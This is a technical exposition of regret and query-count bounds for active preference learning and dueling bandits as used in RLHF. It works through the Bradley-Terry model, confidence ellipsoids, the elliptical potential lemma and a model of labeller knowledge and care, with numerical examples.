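# Regret and query-count bounds for active preference learning with noisy human labellers

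## Learning from comparisons, regret, and the cost of questions

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns which options are good by choosing pairs of them and asking someone which of the two is better. Its best-known use is in training language models, where people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a numerical reward to their choices. These comparisons are expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) cite zephyr-7b-beta, a small open language model whose fine-tuning relied on about 62,000 labelled pairs. A designer therefore wants to limit both regret, which is the value lost by choosing badly, and the number of questions that people have to answer.

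Suppose an assistant drafts several answers to a user's question and must deliver one of them. It may also make a query, which means showing two of the drafts to a person, the labeller, and asking which is better.

### Options, rewards and rounds

Each draft is represented by a feature vector $x$, a list of $d$ numbers that describe it. The reward is linear, so a draft's real value is the inner product $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the true reward vector. The learner is given the feature vectors but not $\theta$. Suppose $d = 2$, with one number for accuracy and one for clarity, and there are three drafts: A = (0.4, 0.1), B = (0.2, 0.4) and C = (0.1, 0.1). If $\theta$ = (4, 2), the drafts are worth 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6, and the gap $\Delta$ between the best draft and the next best is 0.2.

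A round then runs as follows.

1. A user's question arrives, with $K$ candidate drafts.
2. The learner picks a draft to deliver and a rival to set beside it.
3. The learner decides whether to ask. If it asks, the labeller names the better draft, and the learner adds the answer to its data and refits its estimate of $\theta$. If it does not ask, its data and its estimate stay as they were.
4. The user gets the delivered draft. The learner loses the difference between the best draft's value and the delivered one's, and it never observes that loss.

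Many procedures query the labeller in every round. In Ji and colleagues' protocol, the learner queries only when its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the response slope

Something has to connect the labeller's answers to $\theta$. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

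$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \sigma(\theta \cdot (x - x')), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}.$$

In the example the labeller prefers A to B with probability 0.55, B to C with probability 0.73 and A to C with probability 0.77. (Real labellers may judge by weights other than $\theta$, and may slip when they answer; knowledgeability and care are the names for how little they do either. For now the labeller judges by $\theta$ itself.)

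The formula depends only on differences in reward. If every draft gained ten points, the labeller's answers would be just as likely as before, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of reward. The model also gives each option a single score, which excludes circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in their survey of the field, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that preferences can contain such cycles, and that it is then no longer obvious what counts as the best option.

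How much a learner gains from an answer depends on the slope of $\sigma$ at the pair's score difference $v$, which is $\sigma(v)(1 - \sigma(v))$. The slope peaks at 1/4 when the two options are equally good and falls off exponentially as the difference grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the flat part of the curve saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. If a learner believes the difference is 5 when it is really 8, it expects the worse option to win about 7 times in 1,000 comparisons, but the true rate is about 1 in 3,000. The learner needs many hundreds of answers to detect this error. If it believed the difference was 0 when it was really 3, it would detect the error almost immediately, because the worse option would win about 47 times in 1,000 instead of the expected 500.

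The response slope $\kappa$ is the smallest slope over the score differences that can occur. If differences can reach $D$, then $1/\kappa = e^{D} + 2 + e^{-D}$, which is 9.5 for $D = 2$, 150 for $D = 5$ and about 22,000 for $D = 10$. Over the three pairs in the example, $\kappa$ is 0.18. But a learner given only the bounds that $\theta$ has length at most 4.47 and that the difference between a pair's feature vectors has length at most 1 must allow for score differences up to 4.47, which makes $\kappa$ 0.011. Ji and colleagues use $\kappa$ for the slope, as here, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for the reciprocal.

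### Several kinds of regret

Cumulative regret is the total value lost over all rounds by not choosing the best option. Simple regret is the value lost by the final recommendation alone. The assistant works with the same three drafts in each of the five rounds below.

| Round | Delivered | Rival | Asked? | Labeller prefers | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | yes | B | 1.2 |
| 2 | B | C | yes | B | 0.2 |
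| 3 | B | A | yes | A | 0.2 |
| 4 | A | none | no | | 0 |
| 5 | A | none | no | | 0 |

Cumulative regret is 1.6. If the learner now recommends A, its simple regret is 0. This result was partly luck, because the labeller had a 0.45 probability of preferring B in round 3. A learner that stayed with B after that answer would have finished with a cumulative regret of 2.0 and a simple regret of 0.2.

The table counts only the loss of the delivered draft, as Ji and colleagues do, because a user is affected only by the answer they end up with. Other papers also count the rival's loss. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, average the losses of the two options, which gives 1.5 over the five rounds if a round showing A alone is treated as A compared with itself. Zhang and colleagues use the sum, which is 3.0. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai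 and colleagues, 2024) defines both average regret and weak regret, which counts only the loss of the better option and comes to 0.4. The same behaviour can therefore score anywhere from 0.4 to 3.0, so bounds from two papers can be compared only after checking which convention each uses. The convention also affects which comparisons a learner can make without adding to its loss. If only the delivered option counts, the learner can set a terrible rival beside it at no extra loss, but if both count, the only comparison with zero loss is the best option against itself, which teaches the learner nothing.

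A bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on simple regret, at least when the rounds are alike. If the learner recommends the choice it made in a randomly picked round, its expected loss is the cumulative regret divided by $T$, the number of rounds. Low simple regret does not imply low cumulative regret, since a learner can choose bad drafts for a thousand rounds and still finish with a good recommendation. When only the final policy matters, it makes sense to bound simple regret directly. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) gives a simple-regret bound of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is an effective dimension, so halving the guaranteed loss takes about four times as many comparisons.

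Regret guarantees also differ in which $\theta$ they cover. Worst-case regret is the largest expected regret over all reward vectors that the assumptions allow. Bayesian regret averages over a prior on $\theta$. It is the usual measure for posterior sampling, which draws a reward vector from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Bayesian regret never exceeds worst-case regret and can be far lower. If a procedure has expected regret 1 on reward vectors that carry 99% of the prior and 100 on the rest, its Bayesian regret is 1.99 and its worst-case regret is 100. The value of a Bayesian guarantee therefore depends largely on how well the prior reflects the reward vectors the learner is likely to face.

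Because the answers are random, a regret bound can hold either in expectation or with probability $1 - \delta$, a distinction Busa-Fekete and colleagues make. With $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 rounds and a regret of at most 1 per round, the runs in which the bound fails could add up to 500 to the expected regret. To bound the expectation, authors often set $\delta = 1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, which reduces that addition to at most 1.

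### Why the number of queries is a separate quantity

The assistant in the table asked three questions. An assistant that delivered A every time and asked about it every time would have had zero regret and five queries. One that delivered C every time without asking would have had a regret of 6.0 and no queries. Regret and query count don't determine each other, so Ji and colleagues report them as two performance measures.

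A single figure can combine regret and query count by subtracting a penalty for each question from the reward, as Tucker and colleagues did in 2023 for bandits with costly observations. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the assistant in the table loses 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 in total, whereas delivering B five times without asking loses only 1.0. Over a hundred rounds, asking is better, because the silent assistant loses 20 while the one that asked has stopped losing anything. The combined figure is convenient if somebody knows the right penalty. Usually the designer measures the labelling budget and answer quality in different units, and then two separate bounds are more useful.

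The number of questions bounds the regret in one special case, where a procedure first searches for the best option and then commits to it permanently. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that if each round adds at most 1 to the regret, the number of comparisons in the search phase bounds the expected regret, up to a constant for the runs in which the search picks the wrong option. A bound on regret does not similarly limit the number of questions, because regret can grow like $\sqrt{T}$ even when the procedure asks a question in every one of the $T$ rounds.

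### From dueling bandits to human feedback

In a multi-armed bandit, which Robbins introduced in 1952, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees a noisy numerical reward. Search engines don't observe such a reward, but they can find out which of two result lists people prefer. Yue and Joachims in 2009, and Yue and colleagues in 2012, developed a theory for this setting and called it dueling bandits, a name that now covers the whole family of problems. Interleaved Filtering, one of their early algorithms, compares a current champion with all the remaining options and drops the losers. Its expected regret is of order $(K/\Delta) \log T$, where the gap $\Delta$ is the best option's probability of winning minus one half.

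A bound with a factor of $K$ is tolerable when the options are ten search rankings but useless when they are all possible answers to a question, so options are described by feature vectors instead. Dudík and colleagues brought contexts, such as the user's question, into dueling bandits in 2015. Saha and Gopalan then gave regret bounds for linear scores and possibly infinite sets of options. They observed that comparing $x$ with $x'$ is equivalent to making one yes-or-no observation at the vector $x - x'$, so they could use the estimation theory of generalised linear models. Their two algorithms have regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{dT \log K}$, and they proved that no algorithm can beat order $\sqrt{dT}$.

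Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began in applied work. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, and language-model developers later used the method on a large scale. By 2023, several groups of theorists were treating RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit, with the prompt as context and the responses as options. Bounds on the number of queries came late. When Ji and colleagues surveyed the work, they found only one earlier paper on regret in dueling bandits that included such a bound, by Sekhari and colleagues in 2023. Other papers have dropped the assumption that the reward is linear. Verma and colleagues fit a neural network, and Zhang and colleagues allow any class of reward functions that contains the true one.

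### What order notation hides

"Regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$" means that the regret stays below some constant times $d\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is large. A tilde over the O means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues keep the logarithm of $T$ visible, so when they claim a regret that does not grow with $T$, they are not hiding a $\log T$ factor. Most papers also treat $\kappa$ as a constant.

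The omissions can be larger than what remains. Take Saha and Gopalan's $d\sqrt{T}$ bound with $d = 10$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The order is 1,000. Their full expression is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\left(1 + \tfrac{2T}{d}\right) + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} \;\times\; \sqrt{2dT\ln\tfrac{T}{d}},$$

plus the cost of some random opening rounds. Even with $\kappa$ at 1/4, a value it can never exceed, this comes to about 30,000. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as in their set-up, a learner that chose the worst option every time would lose at most 10,000. The bound drops below that trivial level only after about 170,000 rounds. The theorem is still informative about growth, but it promises nothing for a project with ten thousand comparisons.

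Terms that do not grow with $T$ can be even worse. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) studies the closely related problem in which each option receives a yes or a no. It cites a 2017 bound that adds a term of order $d^3/\kappa^8$ to its leading term. For $d = 10$ and differences up to 2, that term is 68 billion, not counting a further factor that depends on how varied the contexts are. The corresponding term in the paper's own bound is $d^{2.5}/\kappa^{2.5}$, or about 89,000.

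Much recent work has focused on reducing the leading term of the regret bound. Verma and colleagues prove a bound of order $d\sqrt{T}/\kappa$, where $d$ is again an effective dimension. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) improves this to $d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$. For reward differences up to 5, the factor involving $\kappa$ falls from about 150 to about 12. Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential factor from every term that grows like a power of $T$, even for general reward classes. The factor remains in a term that grows logarithmically in $T$, so it still matters when $T$ is modest.

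### The confidence ellipsoid

Most of the proofs rely on bounding how far the learner's estimate can be from the truth and how long that estimate can remain uncertain.

Write $z_i$ for the difference between the two feature vectors in the $i$-th query, and after $n$ queries set

$$V_n = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

The matrix $V_n$ records how much the questions so far have covered each direction of feature space. The uncertainty of a pair with difference $z$ is $u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top V_n^{-1} z}$. If $z$ has length 1, the uncertainty starts at 1 and falls to $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ questions about that same pair. Pairs whose differences are orthogonal to $z$ remain as uncertain as they were at the start.

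The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all vectors $\theta'$ with $(\theta' - \hat\theta)^\top V_n (\theta' - \hat\theta) \le \rho^2$, where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate and $\rho$ is the confidence radius. It is thin in the directions that the queries have covered and long in the others. With probability $1 - \delta$, the true $\theta$ lies inside the ellipsoid after every query, so the estimated score difference of any pair is wrong by at most $\rho\,u(z)$.

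Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved the result for numerical rewards, and it holds even though the learner picks each question in the light of earlier answers. Comparisons need one more step, which Ji and colleagues carry out. The fitted $\hat\theta$ balances the observed answers against the predicted ones, so the accumulated noise in the answers equals, apart from a small correction for regularisation, a matrix times the error $\hat\theta - \theta$. That matrix has the form of $V_n$ with each $z_i z_i^\top$ multiplied by a slope of the response curve. Since every slope is at least $\kappa$, the matrix is at least $\kappa V_n$, and dividing by it costs a factor $1/\kappa$. For pairs of length at most 1 and a $\theta$ of length at most $S$, the calculation gives

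$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(S + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d\ln\left(1 + \tfrac{n}{d}\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right),$$

provided that the estimate, too, stays in the region where the slope is at least $\kappa$. (Ji and colleagues write $\beta$ for this radius.)

In the running example, $S = 4.47$, $\kappa = 0.011$ and $\delta = 0.05$. To be sure that A beats B, the learner needs $\rho\,u(z)$ below 0.2, which takes about 11 million questions if it asks only about that pair. With similarly noisy numerical scores, the factor $1/\kappa$ is absent and about 1,100 questions would be enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over about 600 answers about this pair names A with probability 95%. The ellipsoid is therefore very pessimistic here, almost entirely because the number of questions grows with the square of $1/\kappa$. However, it covers every pair at once, including pairs that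 nobody has compared.

### The elliptical potential lemma

The second tool needs no assumption about the labeller. For any $n$ queries on pairs of length at most 1, take each pair's uncertainty just before the learner asks about it. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\left(1,\, u(z_i)^2\right) \le 2d\ln\left(1 + \tfrac{n}{d}\right).$$

If the radius of the confidence ellipsoid is held fixed, a question about a pair with uncertainty $u$ divides its volume by $\sqrt{1+u^2}$. A question about an unfamiliar pair therefore shrinks the ellipsoid a lot, while one about a familiar pair hardly changes it. Since $n$ questions of bounded length can shrink the volume only so far, large reductions must be rare.

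The proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues follows the picture closely. They trace the idea to work by Lai, Robbins and Wei around 1980. The determinant of $V_n$ equals the product of the factors $1 + u(z_i)^2$. It is also at most $(1 + n/d)^d$, because the trace of $V_n$ is at most $d + n$ and, for a given trace, the determinant is largest when the trace is spread evenly over the directions. Taking logarithms and using $\min(1, a) \le 2\ln(1 + a)$ gives the lemma.

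For $d = 10$, the squared uncertainties of a thousand queries sum to at most 92, and those of ten thousand to at most 138. If there is only one direction and the same pair is queried a thousand times, the actual sum is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/1000$, about 7.5, and the bound is 13.8. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) gives a second proof using the eigenvalues of $V_n$. It also cites a matching lower bound for the sum of the unsquared uncertainties, so the dependence on the number of rounds cannot be improved.

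Combining the two tools gives the familiar $d\sqrt{T}$ bound. Suppose the learner delivers the draft that maximizes the score relative to the rival plus $\rho$ times the uncertainty. If $\theta$ is in the ellipsoid, the loss in that round is at most $2\rho\,u(z)$, where $z$ is the pair being compared. If the learner queries in every round, the lemma and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bound the sum of the uncertainties by $\sqrt{2dT\ln(1 + T/d)}$. The radius contributes a factor of $\sqrt{d}/\kappa$, so the total loss is at most of order $d\sqrt{T}/\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors.

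The lemma also limits the number of questions. If the learner asks only about pairs whose uncertainty exceeds some level $\Gamma$, each query adds at least $\Gamma^2$ to the total that the lemma bounds, so the number of queries $n$ satisfies $n\Gamma^2 \le 2d\ln(1 + n/d)$. With $d = 10$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, the learner can make at most about 14,600 queries, however long the assistant runs. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) states a counting version of the lemma whose bound also doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

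## Describing a labeller's knowledge and care

So far the labeller has judged drafts by the true reward vector and has erred only through the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula. Real labellers can also be wrong about what makes a draft good. A reviewer of medical answers may read every draft closely and still pick the worse one because they give tone too much weight. A specialist may know what matters but press the wrong button when tired. Asking again will usually correct the specialist's slip, but the reviewer will probably give the same wrong answer. The guarantees a learner can offer therefore depend on which of these faults its labellers have.

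### The two-parameter model

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, describe a labeller by two numbers, knowledgeability $\lambda$ and care $\beta$. Knowledgeability determines how close the labeller's reward vector $\vartheta$ is likely to be to the true one:

$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\theta,\; I/\lambda^2\right).$$

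Each coordinate of $\vartheta$ is the true weight plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. Care determines how closely the answers follow $\vartheta$:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \sigma\left(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot (x - x')\right).$$

A labeller's $\vartheta$ stays the same for all their answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which $\lambda$ is infinite and $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 0, the labeller chooses each option with probability 1/2, however much they know. If $\beta$ is infinite, they always choose the option they rate higher, which is the better option only if their $\vartheta$ ranks the pair correctly.

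The two parameters come from *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023), where an expert demonstrates good actions instead of comparing pairs. The expert picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot a)$, which reduces to the comparison formula when there are only two actions. Earlier work by Beliaev and colleagues assumed an expert who knows $\theta$ perfectly and sometimes acts at random. Hao and colleagues considered perfect knowledge unrealistic, so they added $\lambda$. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for labellers who compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

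In the running example, drafts A = (0.4, 0.1) and B = (0.2, 0.4) are worth 1.8 and 1.6. Suppose a labeller with $\lambda = 1$ has $\vartheta$ = (3.5, 2.9) instead of the true (4, 2), so they slightly undervalue accuracy and overvalue clarity. They score A at 1.69 and B at 1.86. More care makes this labeller more likely to choose the worse draft, B, with the probability rising from 0.54 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.85 at $\beta = 10$. For a labeller who knew $\theta$, the same increase in care would raise the probability of correctly choosing A from 0.55 to 0.88.

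Both parameters are hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ must both fall by a factor of ten to describe the same person. It is safer to compare papers using $\beta\Delta$ and $\lambda\Delta/|z|$, which don't depend on the units. Here $z = x - x'$ is the difference between the feature vectors, $|z|$ is its length and $\Delta = \theta \cdot z$ is the gap. The labeller's answers also depend on $\beta$ and $\vartheta$ only through their product, so a labeller with $\beta = 1$ and $\vartheta = (4, 2)$ is indistinguishable from one with $\beta = 2$ and $\vartheta = (2, 1)$. Anyone who wants to estimate care from labels must therefore fix the scale of the rewards first.

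The normal distribution around $\theta$ is a strong assumption, because it implies that labellers have no common bias and know every feature equally well. The error in a labeller's judgement of a pair has standard deviation $|z|/\lambda$, so for a given gap, pairs with very different features are harder to judge in the model than pairs with similar features. A real labeller might judge clarity very well and accuracy poorly, which a single $\lambda$ can't represent.

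Both papers by Agnihotri and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in a second way. Suppose a developer has comparisons from the general public and wants to adapt an assistant to one user. Then $\theta$ is what this user wants, $\vartheta$ is what the population wants, and $\lambda$ measures how closely the two agree. The formulas are the same, but a difference between $\vartheta$ and $\theta$ no longer means that anyone is mistaken, and the developer needs a different remedy.

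### What repetition corrects

Suppose $x$ is better than $x'$ by a gap $\Delta > 0$, and the learner asks one labeller about this pair repeatedly. The share of answers that name $x$ approaches $\sigma(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot z)$, which is above one half exactly when $\vartheta \cdot z$ is positive. For any $\beta$ above 0, the majority therefore settles on whichever option the labeller rates higher, though this takes more queries when the labeller's care $\beta$ is low.

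Two further results support the view that carelessness averages out. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that, with random queries to labellers who know $\theta$ and have positive, finite $\beta$, the learner's beliefs converge to the true weights. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated ranking school essays by pairwise comparison and found that, at moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. The effect is easier to see for a single close pair, where the coin tosses reduce the better option's average lead per answer by 30%, so the learner needs about twice as many answers to reach the same confidence.

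Ignorance doesn't average out in this way. The labeller's judged difference $\vartheta \cdot z$ is normal with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $|z|/\lambda$, so the final verdict is wrong with probability

$$P(\vartheta \cdot z < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\lambda\Delta}{|z|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The number of answers does not appear in this formula, and neither does $\beta$. For a feature difference of length 1, a gap of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10$, the probability is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%, after any number of answers. With $\lambda = 100$ it would be negligible, and with $\lambda = 1$ it would be 46%, which is little better than guessing. In the running example, a labeller with $\lambda = 1$ ends up preferring B to A with probability 29%, but prefers C to A with a probability of only about 1 in 30,000, because that gap is 1.2.

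Asking different people does help. The average of nine independent $\vartheta$'s has a standard deviation of $1/(3\lambda)$ in each coordinate, so if the learner averages nine people's judged differences, the error rate falls from 16% to $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.1%. A majority vote among the nine is wrong more often, about 0.7% of the time, because it ignores how strongly each person prefers their favourite.

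The benefit of asking different people is just as clear when each person answers only once. With $\beta = 10$ and the other numbers as before, a single answer from a new labeller is right about 70% of the time. The majority of 101 answers, each from a different person, is wrong about 2 times in 100,000. If the same person gives all 101 answers, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

These figures depend on the labellers' errors being independent. Suppose a fifth of the variance in their errors is shared by all of them, perhaps because they followed the same instructions or all overrate long answers. Nine labellers then reach the wrong verdict 3.1% of the time, and even an unlimited number would be wrong 1.3% of the time. Under the second reading of $\lambda$, none of the error averages out. More members of the public give a better estimate of what the public wants, but the difference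 between the public and the user remains, and only information from the user can reveal it.

The meaning of a published guarantee also depends on its definition of error. Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a labeller prefers the worse of two trajectories, where "worse" means worse according to the labeller's own $\vartheta$. By that definition, a perfectly careful labeller with badly wrong weights never makes an error.

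### The regret that remains

A learner that queries only one labeller can learn at most that labeller's $\vartheta$. As the answers accumulate, the confidence ellipsoid shrinks around $\beta\vartheta$, and it can become tiny without containing $\theta$. Asking the same person more questions, even about other pairs, doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose the learner knows $\vartheta$ exactly and delivers the labeller's favourite of two options for $T$ rounds. Its expected regret is

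$$T\,\Delta\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\lambda\Delta}{|z|}\right).$$

With a gap of 0.1, $\lambda = 10$ and $|z| = 1$, this is 0.016 per round, or 159 over 10,000 rounds. If the two options were equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the learner has no better way to use this labeller's answers. To do better, it would need another source of information, such as other labellers or the user's numerical scores, which Agnihotri and colleagues assume in the later, online phase of their 2024 procedure.

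The regret is small when the gap is tiny, because each mistake then adds little regret, and when the gap is large, because the labeller then rarely makes one. It is largest when $\Delta$ is about $0.75\,|z|/\lambda$, where it equals $0.17\,T|z|/\lambda$. The worst-case regret from ignorance is therefore linear in $T$ and of order $1/\lambda$. In the example it is 170 over 10,000 rounds. With $m$ independent labellers it falls by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so nine of them would reduce it to 57.

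The argument extends to $K$ options. Let $a^*$ be the truly best option and $a$ the labeller's favourite. Since the labeller rates $a$ at least as highly as $a^*$, the product $\vartheta \cdot (a^* - a)$ is at most zero, and therefore

$$\theta \cdot (a^* - a) \;\le\; (\theta - \vartheta) \cdot (a^* - a).$$

The right-hand side contains only the labeller's error. For a fixed pair, this error has a standard deviation of at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is the length of the longest feature difference. The expected maximum error over $K$ options is at most $(D/\lambda)\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which again has order $1/\lambda$. With ten options, $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the bound is 0.21 per round. More options increase the chance that the labeller overrates one of them, but only slowly.

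Bayesian regret can be much smaller than worst-case regret, because gaps of the most damaging size may be rare. If the prior for the gap is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and $s$ is much larger than $|z|/\lambda$, the average loss per round for two options is about $0.2\,|z|^2/(\lambda^2 s)$, so Bayesian regret still grows linearly in $T$. With $s = 1$, $|z| = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, it is about 20 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 170 in the worst case.

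A large enough gap makes the term harmless. Since $\Phi(-v)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-v^2/2}$ for positive $v$, the expected regret over all $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta/2$ whenever

$$\Delta \ge \frac{|z|}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln T}.$$

For $\lambda = 10$, $|z| = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the gap has to be at least 0.43. A million rounds would raise this only to 0.53. Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) use a similar quantity, $\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt{d}\,T)}/\lambda$, to represent the information lost through limited knowledge. It is 0.47 in the same case with $d = 10$, but only 0.035 at the default values in their experiments, $\lambda = 100$, $d = 4$ and $T = 100$. Their standard simulated labeller therefore knows nearly everything that matters, so results at that setting provide little evidence about less knowledgeable labellers.

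### How many answers separate two options

If the labeller knows $\theta$, slips are the only problem. Suppose the learner has to determine which of two options, A and B, is better, given that the gap between them is $\Delta$. An answer naming A has probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if A is better and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if B is better. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^{\beta\Delta}$, so each answer for A raises the log-odds that A is better by $\beta\Delta$, and each answer for B lowers them by the same amount. The log-odds therefore depend on the answers only through the number for A minus the number for B.

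In Abraham Wald's sequential test, the learner starts from even odds and keeps asking the labeller until the log-odds favour one option by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, or 95% confidence. It then picks that option.

Wald's equation gives the expected number of answers. It states that the expected total movement of the log-odds equals the expected number of answers multiplied by the average movement per answer. If A is better, an answer moves the log-odds up by $\beta\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and down by the same amount otherwise, so the average movement is $\beta\Delta\tanh(\beta\Delta/2)$. At the end the log-odds are at $+2.94$ with probability 0.95 and at $-2.94$ with probability 0.05, which averages 2.65. Hence

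$$E[n] \approx \frac{2.65}{\beta\Delta\,\tanh(\beta\Delta/2)} \approx \frac{5.3}{(\beta\Delta)^2} \quad \text{when } \beta\Delta \text{ is small.}$$

| $\beta\Delta$ | Probability that one answer is right | Lead needed | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 15 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 30 | 530 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 295 | 53,000 |

The lead has to be a whole number, which raises the formula's counts by up to about 3%. When the answers are closer to coin flips, each one is weaker evidence, so the learner needs a longer lead, which contributes one factor of $1/(\beta\Delta)$. The better option also gains its lead more slowly, which contributes the other factor.

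Drafts A and B in the running example have $\beta\Delta = 0.2$ when $\beta = 1$. The sequential test needs about 133 answers on average, whereas the bound from Hoeffding's inequality required about 600. Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, since a majority vote of fixed size needs only about 270 answers for 95% accuracy. The rest comes from stopping early when the answers agree. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error probabilities has a lower expected number of answers, so a procedure that settles such pairs much faster must use other information.

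The 2024 paper by Agnihotri and colleagues gives a much smaller count. For two options, even prior odds and an error of 5%, it requires only $2.94/(\beta\Delta)$ answers, which is 3 when $\beta\Delta$ is 1 and about 29 when it is 0.1. The proof takes the probability of the data to be $\sigma(\beta\Delta)^N$, where $N$ is the number of stored comparisons. This is correct only if all $N$ answers name the better option, and real answers disagree when $\beta\Delta$ is small. The formula instead gives the lead the learner needs, meaning how many more answers must name one option than the other. When $\beta\Delta$ is 0.1, reaching a lead of about 29 takes about 530 answers on average. The paper's requirement for $K$ options has the same dependence on $1/(\beta\Delta)$, so neither formula is suitable for sizing a dataset of close comparisons.

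The sequential test also has a weakness, because the learner needs to know the size of the gap to set it up. Suppose the learner sets it up for $\beta\Delta = 0.2$ and waits for a lead of 15. If the true value is 0.4, the test needs only 76 answers on average and errs 0.25% of the time. If the true value is 0.1, it needs 191 answers on average and errs 18% of the time. With an exact tie, it asks 225 questions on average and picks at random, so the only harm is the wasted questions. When the gap is unknown, it is safest to set the test for the smallest gap that still matters.

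If the labeller's knowledge is limited, the test finds only the option that this labeller prefers, and a learner that takes $\lambda$ into account may never become confident. With a gap of 0.1 in one direction or the other, as before, and with $|z| = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the log-odds are $2\lambda^2\Delta y/|z|^2 = 20y$ even if the learner finds the labeller's judged difference $y = \vartheta \cdot z$ exactly. A typical $y$ of 0.1 gives odds of $e^2$ to 1, or 88% confidence. To exceed 95%, $|y|$ has to be at least 0.147, which is true for only about a third of labellers. With the others, the learner has to ask someone else or accept less confidence.

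### What one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how much an answer tells the learner about an unknown quantity. It adds up over independent answers, and one divided by the total is approximately the variance of a good estimate. For a comparison, let $p = \sigma(\beta\,\vartheta \cdot z)$ be the probability that the labeller prefers $x$, and let $y$ now be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. With $v = \beta\,\vartheta \cdot z$, the log-likelihood of the answer is

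$$y v - \ln(1 + e^{v}).$$

Its second derivative in $v$ is $-p(1-p)$, whatever the answer was. As $v$ is $\beta$ times the judged difference, one answer carries information

$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

about that difference. The corresponding matrix for the whole vector $\vartheta$ is $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. Jayasinghe and colleagues derive the version with $\beta = 1$ for items that each have a separate score, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it for reward models with feature vectors.

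The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the response curve, which is 1/4 at a tie and close to zero for a lopsided pair. With $\beta = 1$, estimating a score difference with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 400 answers if the options are nearly equal, but about 15,000 if one is better by 5, because the curve is almost flat there. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

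In a near-tie, by contrast, the answers are noisy and no single one can be trusted to name the better option, but how often each option is chosen depends strongly on the score difference. Unpredictable answers are not always informative, though. A labeller with $\beta = 0$ gives completely unpredictable answers that carry no information, because the factor $\beta^2$ is zero. Two identical drafts also produce a perfect tie, and the answers are equally useless because $z = 0$.

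A learner usually wants to know the weights, and their effect is easier to see when the feature difference $z$ is larger. If the learner could stretch $z$ freely in one direction, the information about the weight in that direction would be proportional to $v^2 p(1-p)$. This is greatest when $v$ is about 2.4, where the labeller picks their favourite 92% of the time. The best pair for learning a weight may therefore be moderately lopsided.

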